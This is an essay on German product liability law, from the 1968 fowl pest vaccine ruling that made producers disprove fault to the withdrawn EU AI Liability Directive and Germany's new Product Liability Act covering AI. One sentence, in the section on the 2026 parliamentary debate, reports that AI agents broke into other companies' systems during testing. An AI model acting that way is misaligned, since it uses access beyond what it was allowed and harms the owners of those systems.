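# Germany's 1968 fowl pest ruling and the burden of proof in claims against AI producers

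## What the court decided in 1968, and why

On 26 November 1968 the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, BGH), Germany's highest court for civil disputes, upheld a chicken farmer's claim against a vaccine manufacturer. The vaccine had given her birds the disease it was meant to prevent. She could not show that anyone at the company had been careless, which would ordinarily have defeated her claim under German law. But the court held that the company had to prove it was not at fault. Lawyers call the case *Hühnerpest*, the German word for fowl pest. According to *Germany* (2016), a chapter in the collection *European Product Liability*, the country's special law of product liability began with this case.

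The same reasoning now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. A person harmed by an AI system may know as little about how its producer built and tested it as the farmer knew about how the vaccine bottles were filled. Whether that person should get similar help with proof depends a good deal on what the judges decided in 1968 and what they declined to decide.

### The ordinary rule

German tort law, which deals with wrongs outside contract, starts from § 823 of the Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, BGB). Under § 823(1), anyone who "intentionally or negligently" (*German Civil Code (BGB)*, English version) and unlawfully injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or other right must compensate them for the damage. The injured person has to prove that one of those interests was injured, that the defendant's conduct caused the injury, and that the defendant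 was at fault, meaning that the defendant acted intentionally or failed to take the care required. § 823(2) adds a claim against anyone who breaches a protective statute, meaning a law intended to protect other people. This claim also requires fault, even if the statute itself can be breached without it.

When a judge cannot find out whether a worker was careless, the burden of proof determines who loses, ordinarily the injured person. Reversing the burden moves the risk of losing to the defendant for one element of the claim, such as fault. The reversal makes no difference when the facts are clear, because a defendant who can show that it took all proper care wins either way.

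A rebuttable presumption often has the same effect. Once the claimant has shown certain facts, the court takes a further fact as true unless the other side disproves it, and raising doubts is usually not enough. Under German sales law, for example, courts presume that a defect that appears soon after delivery was there from the start. The law firm GvW (2026) explains that the seller must fully prove the contrary.

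### The chickens and the vaccine

The facts come from F.H. Lawson and B.S. Markesinis's translation of the BGH's *Hühnerpest* decision (1968). On 19 November 1963 a vet, Dr H, inoculated the farmer's chickens against fowl pest. The disease broke out a few days later. More than 4,000 birds died, and over 100 more were slaughtered.

The vaccine came from a batch numbered ALD 210. The Paul Ehrlich Institute in Frankfurt, a public body, had inspected the batch on 18 October and released it for use. The company filled the bottles it sold only after this inspection. It had a machine that filled and sealed small bottles under negative pressure, but its staff filled the larger ones openly, by hand, in a closed room under ultraviolet light. The vet had bought 500 cc bottles in early November. On 22 November he inoculated the flock on another farm, and fowl pest broke out there too. Three more poultry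 farms in Württemberg had outbreaks at about the same time, all after using vaccine from ALD 210.

The veterinary inspector in Stuttgart sent several bottles to a federal research institute, which found bacteria in some of them and active virus. The Paul Ehrlich Institute also found active virus and unsterile bottles. The company had killed the virus with formaldehyde, but killed virus can become active again under certain conditions. The company's own expert, Professor Dr E, thought it highly probable that bacteria had entered while the bottles were being filled by hand, and the appeal court concluded that these bacteria had reactivated the virus. It noted that the part of the batch without bacteria had done no harm. How the bacteria got in remained unknown. An employee might have made a mistake, or the bottling method itself might have been at fault. Professor E thought contamination was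 possible even if everyone had followed the precautions.

### The routes the court refused

The appeal court had found for the farmer in contract. The company had sold the vaccine to the vet, and a seller is liable to its buyer for its staff's carelessness. The vet had lost nothing, but the appeal judges allowed him to claim for the farmer's loss, and he had assigned that claim to her. The BGH rejected this. German courts let a buyer claim for someone else's loss only where the loss would normally have been the buyer's own and a special legal relationship has shifted it to the other person. The dead chickens could never have been the vet's loss. The farmer also could not rely on the sale as a contract that protected outsiders, because such protection requires a close tie, usually a personal one, in which the buyer is responsible for the outsider's welfare. The judges also worried that the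 appeal court's argument would make manufacturers of food, toiletries and medicines liable in contract to people they had never dealt with, since these manufacturers all know that harm will fall on the final user.

The court did not think the company had given the farmer a tacit warranty of its own. A producer does not promise to pay for defects by putting its name and trade mark on a package, and no reasonable user reads an advertisement that way. The judges gave more attention to a theory the scholar Lorenz had put forward in 1963, that a producer invites users to trust its goods and should be liable if that trust proves misplaced. They doubted that the theory could support a claim, and in any event it did not fit these facts, because the farmer had trusted her vet. She could not have bought the vaccine herself, since the company could supply it only to vets and only a vet could use it.

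Diederichsen, another scholar, had argued in 1967 that a manufacturer should be liable for every defect in its products, whoever was to blame. Under that rule, the plaintiff would have received the money at once. The court said that liability without fault was incompatible with existing law and that only the legislature, not judges, could introduce it. The legislature did so two decades later, when Germany implemented a European directive on defective products. Although the court had rejected his proposal, Diederichsen published an approving note on the judgment.

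### Why the producer has to explain

That left tort, and § 823. The court took two routes through it, each of which was enough for the farmer to win.

One route was through the Medicines Act of 1961, § 6 of which prohibited putting medicines with such harmful effects into circulation. The judges read this as a protective statute, for animals as well as people. The company had breached it by delivering the bottles, and the court presumed fault from a proven breach of such a statute. The company could rebut the presumption only with facts that disproved its fault. The presumption stood as long as a possible cause that lay within the company's area of responsibility and might point to fault remained unexplained.

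The other route mattered more for later cases because it needed no special statute. The court held that, under § 823(1) alone, the producer of a defective industrial product must show that the producer was not to blame by explaining how the defect arose.

The court reasoned that an injured person's ability to prove fault depends on how far she can reconstruct what happened inside the factory. The size of the business, its division into departments and its technical, chemical or biological processes make it practically impossible for her to find the cause. She therefore cannot show a judge whether the cause was a management failure, a workman's mistake, an isolated breakdown of the sort that can happen at any time, or a danger that nobody could have foreseen with the science of the time.

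Courts had already taken a milder approach, accepting evidence of a course of events that, in ordinary experience, pointed to bad organisation in the factory. The BGH thought this was no longer enough, because a producer could too often describe an innocent way the defect might have arisen, using evidence from its own works that an outsider could hardly contradict. After 1968, a producer could no longer clear itself just by showing that the defect might have had an innocent cause.

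Unlike the injured person, the producer oversees production, decides how the manufacturing runs and controls the finished goods as they leave. The court therefore considered it "better able to explain the facts or to bear the consequences" of having no explanation. Better access to the facts is a reason to ask the producer for an account, but it does not by itself settle what should happen when the producer looks and finds nothing. To settle that, the judges reasoned that a producer is responsible for its own sphere, so an unknown cause that lies within that sphere is also one of the producer's risks.

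The judges drew on existing rules that shifted the burden of proof. Under § 836 of the Civil Code, once an injured person had shown that bad construction or maintenance caused a building to collapse, its possessor had to prove that he had done everything to avert the danger. The Code had comparable rules for employers and keepers of animals, and the courts had long applied such rules in contract cases. The court saw no ground for treating tort cases differently if the same reasons applied.

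It remained fault-based liability, though. The court said expressly that the producer's interests entitled it to a chance to prove that it was blameless.

The farmer still had to prove that the vaccine came from the company, that it contained active virus when the company delivered it, and that this virus caused the outbreak. The laboratories had found live virus in bottles from the same batch, and the pattern of outbreaks also pointed to the vaccine. More generally, a claimant must prove her injury, a defect that arose within the producer's sphere of organisation and risk, and the causal link between them. The ruling shifts only the burden of proof on fault to the producer.

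### Why the company could not clear itself

The company seemed to have a good defence. Professor E told the court that the company's methods were "not unsatisfactory" and met normal requirements, and that it had not carelessly neglected any necessary precaution.

His own report undermined him, because it called filling by hand an "older method" that was tolerable but needed improvement. He recommended a better clean bench with ultraviolet light and dry sterilisers for the large containers. The company's steriliser had no temperature and pressure gauge, so nobody could check whether it got hot enough. He also recommended indicator tubes that change colour, and dishes of agar or blood set out from time to time to test the filling room for germs.

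The BGH considered these suggestions alongside his statement that making such vaccines requires the highest possible security. By that standard, normal practice was not good enough. The suggested improvements were not far-fetched, and they were neither too expensive nor too technically difficult. The judges also could not rule out that these precautions would have kept the dangerous vaccine out of the bottles.

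Because the company bore the burden of proof, that bare possibility was enough to defeat its defence. It would not have helped the farmer if she had borne the burden. The court did not need proof that the company's negligence had killed the chickens, and no one ever provided it.

### How later judgments extended and limited the rule

In 1968 the judges left open whether the rule should apply to small businesses whose processes an outsider can easily follow, such as family firms and farms. The court settled this on 19 November 1991, after a bride and some of her 54 wedding guests had caught salmonella from a restaurant's puddings. In BGH (1991) it put the burden of proof on the restaurant's owner. The court accepted that making a pudding is simple, but said a guest still cannot know where the eggs came from or how clean the kitchen was. The owner of a small business can also oversee it more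 easily than the manager of a large one, and the judges saw no sensible way to draw a line by size. They softened the result by keeping the owner's duties modest. An owner who buys from a reliable supplier needs to test ingredients only when there is a reason to.

The same judgment set two limits. First, the reversal applies to owners and people who in effect represent the firm, but not to ordinary employees. The owner's wife had made the pudding but was not legally its producer, so the claimant had to prove her fault and could not. Second, the presumption that follows from breach of a protective statute now applies only where the statute prescribes conduct in such detail that a breach suggests negligence, and not where it merely forbids a harmful result. This fits poorly with the court's 1968 reasoning under the Medicines Act, since § 6, as the court described it then, looks very much like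 a ban on a result. The reversal under § 823(1) does not depend on that presumption.

By then the rule had extended beyond manufacturing errors. In the BGH's *Schwimmschalter* decision (1976), a float switch failed to turn off the heating in an industrial degreasing machine, and the machine caught fire. The court held that the machine's maker had to disprove fault whether the switch was unsuitable for the design or was itself defective, even assuming that another firm had supplied it. The rule applied even though the maker and customer had a contract. The claimant, an insurer, still had to prove that a defective or unsuitable switch had caused the fire.

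Producers can also be liable for poor instructions. The University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law*, a list of translated German cases, includes a judgment of 11 July 1972 against the maker of an anaesthetic. A doctor had injected it into an artery instead of a vein, and the patient needed an amputation. The maker's warning had not made the special danger clear enough.

The BGH's *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009), about side airbags that went off without a collision, gives the fullest account of what a producer must do to count as careful. A design is defective if its conception falls below the required level of safety. That level is set by the latest state of science and technology, which an industry's practice may lag behind, as the vaccine maker's had. A producer need not adopt a safer design that exists only in plans, and it is not liable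 for a defect that nobody could have detected when the product went on sale. If the design leaves a risk to health, the producer must give a warning even when there is only a serious suspicion of harm.

The reversal of the burden of proof helps injured people less in design cases, because the court applies essentially the same objective standards to the safety that people may expect and to the producer's duties under § 823(1). An injured person who has proved a design defect has therefore already proved much of what makes the producer's conduct wrongful, without relying on the 1968 rule.

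In the exploding bottle cases, the court went further and made it easier for claimants to prove where a defect arose. BGH (1995) concerned a nine-year-old girl who lost part of her sight when a mineral water bottle burst at her parents' house. The glass might have chipped in the factory, on the way to the shop or in the cellar, and ordinarily she would have had to prove that it happened in the factory. Following a line of cases that began in 1988, the court held that this burden, too, can pass to the producer if it failed in its duty to check the condition of every bottle and remove the dangerous ones.

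The German name for this duty, *Befundsicherungspflicht*, literally means a duty to secure findings. In an earlier bottle case, in December 1992, the court had said that the duty requires the producer to run an effective inspection system, but not to keep a list of each bottle's results. Some commentators have nevertheless been misled by the name into thinking that the duty concerns records. In the girl's case, the judges doubted that the inspection was adequate. About 15,000 bottles passed each hour, so inspectors had to check four every second for cleanliness, filling, labels and damage.

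The 1995 judgment also shows how a reversed burden of proof differs from liability without fault. If the cause turned out to be an invisible hairline crack, and the bottler had tested its bottles under enough pressure for long enough, it would owe the girl nothing in tort for pain and suffering. It was still liable for her financial losses under the Product Liability Act, which had by then introduced liability for defects without fault.

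That Act did not make § 823(1) redundant. In the BGH's *Haftung eines Lieferanten für verunreinigte Düngemittel* (2023), decided on 21 March, a farmer had spread fertiliser contaminated with weedkiller on his rapeseed. The Act covered damage to property only if the property was of a kind ordinarily meant for private use and the owner mainly used it that way. It therefore did not cover his crop, and would not have covered a commercial flock of chickens. His tort claim against a waste disposal firm could still go ahead. The firm had created a new product by selling waste liquid as fertiliser, so it owed the duties of a producer.

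The limits of the 1968 rule are clearest in BGH's *Produkthaftung* (judgment of 1 August 2023, VI ZR 82/22). Surgeons had given a woman an artificial hip in 2007, and its ceramic insert broke four years later. One expert thought that inserts of her size failed more often than the maker's smaller ones, probably because of poorly controlled manufacture, inadequate quality checks or both. The court said he had identified only possible shortcomings as possible causes. The breakage figures were not much help to her either. The rate was 0.82 per cent for the 36-millimetre inserts against 0.2 per cent for all sizes, but there were no adequate data on other makers' inserts of the same size. She also had not proved that the newer ceramic she said the maker should have used was safer.

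In *Product liability*, Lenz and Bertram, who write as lawyers for producers and insurers, welcomed the judgment as confirming the established rules of proof, but accepted that a defect is not always easy for injured people to prove. The chicken farmer had bottles from the same batch, containing live virus, that public laboratories could test, whereas the patient had a broken insert and an expert's suspicion about the factory. Her claim under the Product Liability Act failed because she could not prove a defect. The BGH dismissed her claim under § 823(1) in one sentence for the same reasons, so the question of the maker's fault never arose.

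## The argument for presumptions and disclosure in fault claims over AI

A person harmed by an AI system may have no physical object to test, unlike the hip patient, who could show the court a broken insert. The company holds the training data, the logs of what the system did and the test results, much as the vaccine maker controlled the room where its staff filled the bottles. Those who want to make fault easier to prove argue that courts should be able to order the company to hand over this evidence, and should presume part of the claimant's case if a gap remains.

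Few of the modern proposals cite the 1968 ruling. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), a proposal that turned the argument into draft legislation, does not mention it, and notes only that national legal systems already use disclosure and presumptions. Maroudas (2024), in *Fault–Based Liability for Medical Malpractice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, starts instead from the German and Greek rules on doctors' liability. The proposals' similarity to the fowl pest case therefore does not show that they derive from it.

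### Why fault is hard to prove

AI systems can be hard to predict before they act and hard to explain afterwards. In Maroudas's view, for now this mainly makes the cause of harm harder to find, rather than making harm more likely. He is concerned with harm that starts with a human error in building, training, maintaining or using the system. For example, someone may feed it incorrect data, and the algorithm then works correctly but perpetuates the mistake. Different firms may have supplied the software, the data and the network, so there are always several possible culprits. An injured patient has to prove what the error was, who made it, that it led to the system's output, and that the output caused her injury. She lacks the technical knowledge to do this and usually cannot afford expert help.

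Maroudas concludes that the requirement of fault still protects patients adequately, because courts judge care by an objective standard. The general rule that patients must prove fault works against them. He deals only with doctors and hospitals, but the reasoning is arguably stronger against manufacturers, which know more about their systems than a hospital does. Wagner (2022), in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, points out that the user of an autonomous system has little influence over how it behaves, while the manufacturer programmed it and usually keeps some control through updates. The vaccine maker in the 1968 case had no such control once its bottles had left the factory.

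The European Commission also feared that high up-front costs and long proceedings would deter people harmed by AI from claiming at all, and it wanted them to have the same protection as people harmed by other technologies. The AI Act, the EU's law on the safety of AI systems, requires companies to document and log what they do with systems it classes as high-risk, but the draft Act gave injured people no right to see those records. This is a good argument for disclosure, since companies have to keep the records anyway. In the vaccine case, by contrast, some of the evidence had never existed, because the steriliser had no gauge.

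German courts have not always opened such records. Cristina Frattone notes in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that in January 2014 the BGH protected a company's credit-scoring formula as a trade secret.

### Article 3: getting the evidence

The Commission published its proposal on 28 September 2022. It covered fault-based claims outside contract for damage caused by an AI system's output, or by the system's failure to produce one. National law would still have determined what counted as fault and which kinds of damage qualified for compensation.

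Under Article 3, a court could have ordered the provider of a high-risk system (roughly its manufacturer) or a user (a person or body operating it professionally) to disclose relevant evidence. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) gives the example of a company that fails to follow the requirements when it uses AI to recruit staff. People could have applied before suing, to find out whether they had a case and against whom, but only if they had first asked the provider or user for the evidence and been refused. They would also have needed enough facts and evidence to make a claim for damages plausible. After suing, they could have sought evidence from someone other than the defendant only if they had made all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant.

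The Commission limited disclosure to high-risk systems because the AI Act requires detailed records only for those, and it did not want to force makers of less risky systems to keep similar records. For high-risk systems, a court could have ordered disclosure only of what was necessary and proportionate, such as the parts of a data set needed to prove a breach of the AI Act. To protect trade secrets, it could have restricted access to documents and hearings to a small number of people.

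If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could have rebutted this presumption. Refusing the claimant's first, informal request would not have triggered it. The European Commission preferred a presumption to relying on enforcement alone because enforcing an order takes time and money, which injured people may not have.

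Critics disagreed about the plausibility test. Frattone warned on Verfassungsblog that it could overwhelm claimants and make the right to disclosure less useful. Wagner thought the test, together with the European rule that the loser pays the winner's costs, would keep abusive requests to an acceptable level. He saw no danger of importing American-style discovery, in which parties can demand large amounts of each other's documents before trial. Both may be right, because a test that keeps out speculative claims will also keep out some people who were harmed but know too little to say how, and these are the people disclosure is supposed to help.

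### Article 4: presuming one causal link

In a fault-based claim over AI, the claimant has to show that the defendant's fault influenced the system's output, and that the output caused the damage. Article 4 would have helped only with the influence of the fault on the output. The court would have presumed it if the claimant met three conditions:

- The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it after the defendant disobeyed a disclosure order. The fault had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent the damage that occurred.
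- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output.
- The claimant had proved that the output caused the damage.

If a company flies a delivery drone outside its permitted operating area and the drone injures someone there, the breach is reasonably likely to have influenced what the drone did. The presumption would not have applied if the company had merely failed to register with an authority, because that failure is unlikely to have changed the drone's behaviour.

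For high-risk systems, the proposal listed the breaches that counted against a provider: poor training data, too little transparency, a design that prevented effective human oversight, inadequate accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, and failure to correct or recall an unsafe system. Wagner found it odd that the Commission had closed the list for providers of these systems while apparently leaving the list for their users open. He conceded that the requirement of accuracy and robustness was probably broad enough to cover the ordinary duty of care.

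The presumption would not have applied to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. This would have given companies a reason to disclose their records. For all other systems, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link excessively difficult to prove. The claimant would not have had to explain how the system worked or why that made proof hard. In every case the defendant could have rebutted the presumption, for example by proving that something else had caused the damage.

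One recital, a passage explaining the directive's purpose, narrowed the directive considerably by excluding harm caused by a person's own assessment when the AI system had only supplied information or advice. The Commission reasoned that one can trace such harm to a human act in the ordinary way. But Frattone points out in Verfassungsblog that people often rely heavily on a system's preliminary assessment and may not check it properly. Much medical AI seems to supply only information or advice. Maroudas describes software that marks suspicious areas of tissue so that the doctor can concentrate on them. A patient whose doctor missed a tumour in an unmarked area might have got no help from the directive. Frattone thought that courts could have narrowed the exclusion by interpretation.

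### What each rule presumes

Under the 1968 ruling, courts presume fault once the claimant has proved a defect and the harm it caused. The proposal would have had courts presume one causal link once the claimant had proved fault or the court had presumed it.

| What has to be established | 1968 ruling | AI Liability Directive proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The product was defective | Claimant proves it | Not required |
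| The defect or AI output caused the harm | Claimant proves it | Claimant proves it |
| The defendant was at fault | Producer must disprove it | Claimant proves it, unless the defendant disobeys a disclosure order |
| The fault led to the defect or output | Producer bears the risk of doubt | Court presumes it if the conditions are met, and the defendant may disprove it |

If rules like these had governed the chicken farmer's case, she could have asked for the company's records of how it filled the bottles. If the company had disobeyed a court order to produce them, the court would have presumed that it had been careless. If the company had handed over everything and still could not explain how the bacteria got in, she would have had to prove carelessness herself. The expert's criticisms of the equipment might have been enough. She would then have needed to show only a reasonable likelihood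 that the poor equipment had let the bacteria in. In 1968 she did not have to prove carelessness or this causal link.

The two rules are most alike when a defendant refuses to disclose evidence. Wagner describes a "cascade" in which the court responds to the refusal by presuming a breach of duty, and the presumed breach then helps to establish the causal link. A company could have stopped this cascade by obeying the disclosure order, but under the 1968 rule, disclosure does not help a producer whose records explain nothing.

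In other respects the proposal went further than the ruling. It did not require a defect, and it applied to businesses and public bodies that use AI as well as to its producers. German claimants would have lost nothing, because Article 1(4) let member states keep rules more favourable to claimants, and a recital gave reversals of the burden of proof as an example. A person injured by a defective AI product in Germany could have relied on the 1968 rule to shift the burden of proof on fault to the producer, and on Article 3 to seek evidence of a defect, which the hip patient had failed to prove.

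### Why the Commission did not reverse the burden

The European Commission considered a full reversal of the burden of proof but decided against it, fearing that exposing providers and users to more liability would hamper innovation and slow the adoption of AI. It described rebuttable presumptions as the "least interventionist tool" and thought they would fit into the member states' different legal systems without much difficulty.

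The Commission had also consulted the public and received 233 responses. Citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported easing the burden of proof, and wanted liability without fault backed by compulsory insurance. Most businesses thought liability without fault disproportionate. Many, especially smaller ones, could accept some easing of the burden but warned against shifting it completely. The Commission chose a compromise. It would start with presumptions, then review five years after the deadline for national laws whether operators of some AI systems should be liable without fault.

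The proposal's case against reversing the burden of proof was weak. The explanatory memorandum relied on fears that businesses reported, and did not discuss Germany, where producers had had to disprove fault for more than fifty years. The estimate that the measures would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market rested largely on the benefits of having similar rules across the EU, even though the proposal allowed every member state to keep or adopt stricter ones.

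The legal scholar Philipp Hacker called the Commission's approach half-hearted and would have preferred a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. Wagner lists him among those who want operators of AI systems to be strictly liable. Wagner himself opposed strict liability for operators because users have so little control over what these systems do, but he too thought the proposal offered injured people very limited benefits for its complexity.

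He did find some uses for the proposal. If a self-driving vehicle hits a private car and a commercial delivery van, the EU's product liability rules cover the damage to the car but not to the van, whose owner must rely on national tort law. The proposal would have given the van's owner a right to disclosure. It could also have helped people whom an AI system had insulted or discriminated against, and some whose losses were only financial.

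### The withdrawal and the calls to reverse it

The proposal never became law. In 2024, Commission officials prepared an updated draft, the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), to match the final text of the AI Act. On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The announcement followed a Paris summit at which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation of AI, but according to Verfassungsblog the proposal's prospects were already poor. Some members of the European Parliament's consumer protection committee welcomed the decision and called the proposal "unnecessary and premature". Others still wanted common rules on AI liability, and civil society groups protested in an open letter.

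The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. Frattone had expected injured people to lose the most from it. Companies would have needed advice on each country's tort law even with the directive, since it left the main rules of liability to national law.

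The dispute resumed in 2026, after AI agents broke into other companies' systems during testing. On 22 October, members of the European Parliament debated the global governance of AI in Strasbourg. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialist group, called the Commission's withdrawal of the directive "a big mistake" and urged it to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability law that also covered the development and testing of AI. The 2022 proposal would have been an imperfect model for such a law, because its disclosure orders applied only to high-risk systems.

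Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who had helped lead Parliament's work on simplifying the AI Act, replied that the Act already gave Europe a full rulebook, parts of which were not yet in force. She also argued that Europe could not shape global rules while its developers were falling behind those in the United States and China, according to *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026). Views did not always follow party lines. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, names the German conservative Axel Voss among the members who see gaps in the law.

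Kokalari's point about competition is a reason to be careful about adding costs, but the AI Act is not a substitute for a liability law. As the Socialist member Brando Benifei told Soares's publication, fines can punish a company without compensating the people it harmed. In Germany the Act may help them indirectly, because Wagner expects courts to treat its duties as protective statutes under § 823(2), so a breach could give rise to a claim. But the claimant would have to prove the breach without the directive's disclosure orders. She might not get a presumption of fault either, since the BGH now grants one only where a statute prescribes conduct in detail, and Wagner considers the Act's requirements of accuracy and robustness extremely vague.

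Jozef Síkela told Parliament on the Commission's behalf that it had supported the directive but that there had been "a big reluctance by the Council", where national governments sit. He said that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already covered some aspects of liability. Van Sparrentak had compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. But that manufacturer is liable because the charger is defective, even if nobody was careless, so her example supports the product liability rules that the Commission kept better than it supports the fault-based directive that the Commission withdrew.

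## The argument that product liability without fault is enough

The best argument against special fault rules for AI is that someone harmed by software, like someone whose phone charger explodes, does not need a presumption of carelessness. Under defect-based liability, an injured person has to prove a defect, an injury and the causal link between them. She does not have to find out who chose the wrong training data or whether a more careful company would have noticed. From 9 December 2026, the EU's rules on defective products expressly cover AI systems, and they add disclosure orders and presumptions much like those in the withdrawn proposal.

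The second half of the argument comes from German law, which lets an injured person sue under § 823 of the Civil Code and rely on the 1968 ruling where the product rules do not cover a loss. The reform abolishes a €500 deductible for property damage and an €85 million cap on liability for personal injury. When the Bundesrat, which represents the states, warned that the reform would burden companies, the federal government pointed to § 823(1) in reply. It said that neither limit had mattered much, because courts regularly apply that provision, which has no such limits.

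### What the new rules cover

The rules come from the 2024 Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 directive. Germany is implementing it through a new Product Liability Act, based on the federal government's bill of 25 February, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026). The Bundestag's legal affairs committee made a recommendation on the bill before the vote on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), so the Act's wording may differ in places from the bill's. Large differences are unlikely, because the directive generally forbids member states to be stricter or more lenient. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the Bundestag passed the law in October and that it applies from 9 December.

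Under the bill, the 1989 Act continues to govern products that reached the market or entered service by 8 December. An AI system released in November 2026 therefore stays under that Act even if its maker keeps updating it, unless an update changes it so much that it counts as a new product.

Under § 2, software is a product whether people run it on their own device or through the cloud. Software includes AI systems but not information such as the contents of an e-book. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as a business. A company that builds such software into its own commercial product is liable for the software's defects, although the original developer is not. A company that develops an AI system only for its own business can also be liable once it starts using the system in the EU.

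Several companies can be liable for the same harm. The German government gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes because its navigation service suddenly fails. The car's manufacturer and the service's provider are both liable if the manufacturer agreed to the service being connected to the car, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, as many AI developers are, the injured person can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

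A product is defective under § 7 if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider, among other things, the effect of the product's ability to keep learning, how it interacts with other products, and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements. They ordinarily judge a product as it was when it reached the market. But if the manufacturer keeps control of the product because it can still supply updates, § 8 requires courts to judge it as it was when that control ended. A company that still controls its AI system can therefore be liable for a bad update, or for failing to supply one needed to keep the system safe.

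### Disclosure and trade secrets

Section 19 of the bill implements Article 9 of the directive. The German government justifies the section by saying that claimants usually do not know how a manufacturer made a product or how the product works. The judges in the 1968 case said much the same about the farmer, although the bill does not cite their decision as the source of the rule.

A claimant can ask for disclosure once she has sued and presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The government expects that she will usually need only a coherent account of her claim and some concrete signs that it may be right. The court must then order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence in its control, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from information it already holds. The court can also require it to present the evidence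 in a form easy to understand, which could be essential for someone faced with an AI system's raw logs. Defendants can seek evidence from claimants in a similar way.

Unlike the withdrawn proposal, § 19 applies to every kind of product, but claimants can use it only after they sue. They therefore have to risk legal costs before they see any of the company's records.

A company cannot refuse disclosure simply by calling its evidence a trade secret. The court has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy, and it can classify information as confidential if it might be a trade secret. Everyone who sees the information must then keep it secret, even after the case ends, and the court can punish those who do not. The court can also limit access to documents and hearings to a few reliable people, but these must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers.

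The Bundesrat proposed tighter limits, with an express ban on searching for facts irrelevant to the case and a duty on applicants to describe the evidence they want as precisely as they reasonably can. It feared that without this duty, parties would overload the courts and burden their opponents with deliberately sprawling requests. The government rejected both changes, saying the bill already ruled out fishing for evidence because it required claims to be plausible, evidence to be relevant and disclosure to be proportionate.

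Business groups shared the Bundesrat's concern. DIHK (2025), the German chamber of industry and commerce, complained that an earlier ministry draft lacked procedural safeguards suited to German law, even though EU law left room for them. The legal affairs committee held a public hearing on the bill on 13 April 2026 (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll*, 2026). In a written statement that the Bundestag (2026) published with the hearing, the chamber again called for the disclosure rules to preserve procedural fairness.

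The government and the Bundesrat also disagreed about cost. The government assumed that German courts deal with about 10,000 product liability cases a year and that parties would ask for disclosure in a tenth of them. It estimated that each request would take a court 30 minutes and a company 40 minutes, costing companies about €26,000 a year in total. The Bundesrat called the 30 minutes obviously too low and pointed out that claimants lose nothing by asking. It was surely right about the time. A company might be able to copy the file on a batch of vaccine in 40 minutes, but it could hardly collect the training data and test results for an AI system and check them for trade secrets that quickly.

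The government also reassured companies that the new rules create no duty to keep records, because they cover only evidence that already exists. So disclosure alone would not have filled the gaps in the vaccine maker's records.

### Presuming a defect or its effects

§ 20 deals with missing and inconclusive evidence. It carries out Article 10 of the directive, which leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but makes it lighter in five situations:

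| Directive | Bill | What the claimant has to establish | What the court then accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10(2)(a) | § 20(1) no. 1 | The defendant disobeyed a disclosure order | The product was defective |
| Article 10(2)(b) | § 20(1) no. 2 | The product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury | The product was defective |
| Article 10(2)(c) | § 20(1) no. 3 | An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the injury | The product was defective |
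| Article 10(3) | § 20(2) | The product was defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of injury | The defect caused the injury |
| Article 10(4) | § 20(3) | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Whichever of these is likely |

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions. They cover only the defect and the injury, because the manufacturer knows more about these than the claimant does. The claimant must prove the amount of her loss in the ordinary way.

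The rule on safety requirements could help claimants when a company has kept no records. According to one of the directive's recitals, the rule covers products that lack a required device for recording how they are used. If the maker of a high-risk AI system left out the logging that the AI Act requires, a court might presume that the system was defective. A manufacturer would then gain little by avoiding records that it might have to disclose.

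The directive gives a bursting glass bottle as its example of an obvious malfunction. The girl who lost part of her sight in the 1995 case would now benefit from a presumption that the bottle was defective. She could also claim for pain and suffering under the new Act, whereas in 1995 she could do so only in tort. If an AI system steered a car off a clear road, that would probably count as an obvious malfunction too. An overlooked tumour is a harder case, because even a good system will sometimes miss one.

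For AI, § 20(3) is likely to matter most. The German government says that, strictly speaking, it lowers the standard of proof rather than creating a presumption. The claimant must explain why full proof is too difficult, but need not prove it. To decide whether the difficulty is excessive, the court considers the type of product, the technology used (such as machine learning) and the data the claimant would have to analyse. The directive's recitals include the workings of an AI system as an example.

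A claimant still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The hip patient's expert offered only a suspicion, which would probably not have been enough even under § 20(3). But under the new rules the patient could have asked the manufacturer for its inspection records and breakage figures, which might have turned that suspicion into a likelihood. Unlike the 1968 ruling, the new rules help with the part of the case she lost.

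### What a producer can still say in its defence

§ 9 of the bill, which implements Article 11, lists the manufacturer's defences. The manufacturer is not liable if it never put the product into circulation or service, or if complying with the law made the product defective. It is also not liable if the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This last defence is much weaker for AI than for a glass bottle, because a manufacturer that still controls its product cannot use the defence for defects in software or updates, or for the lack of an update needed for safety.

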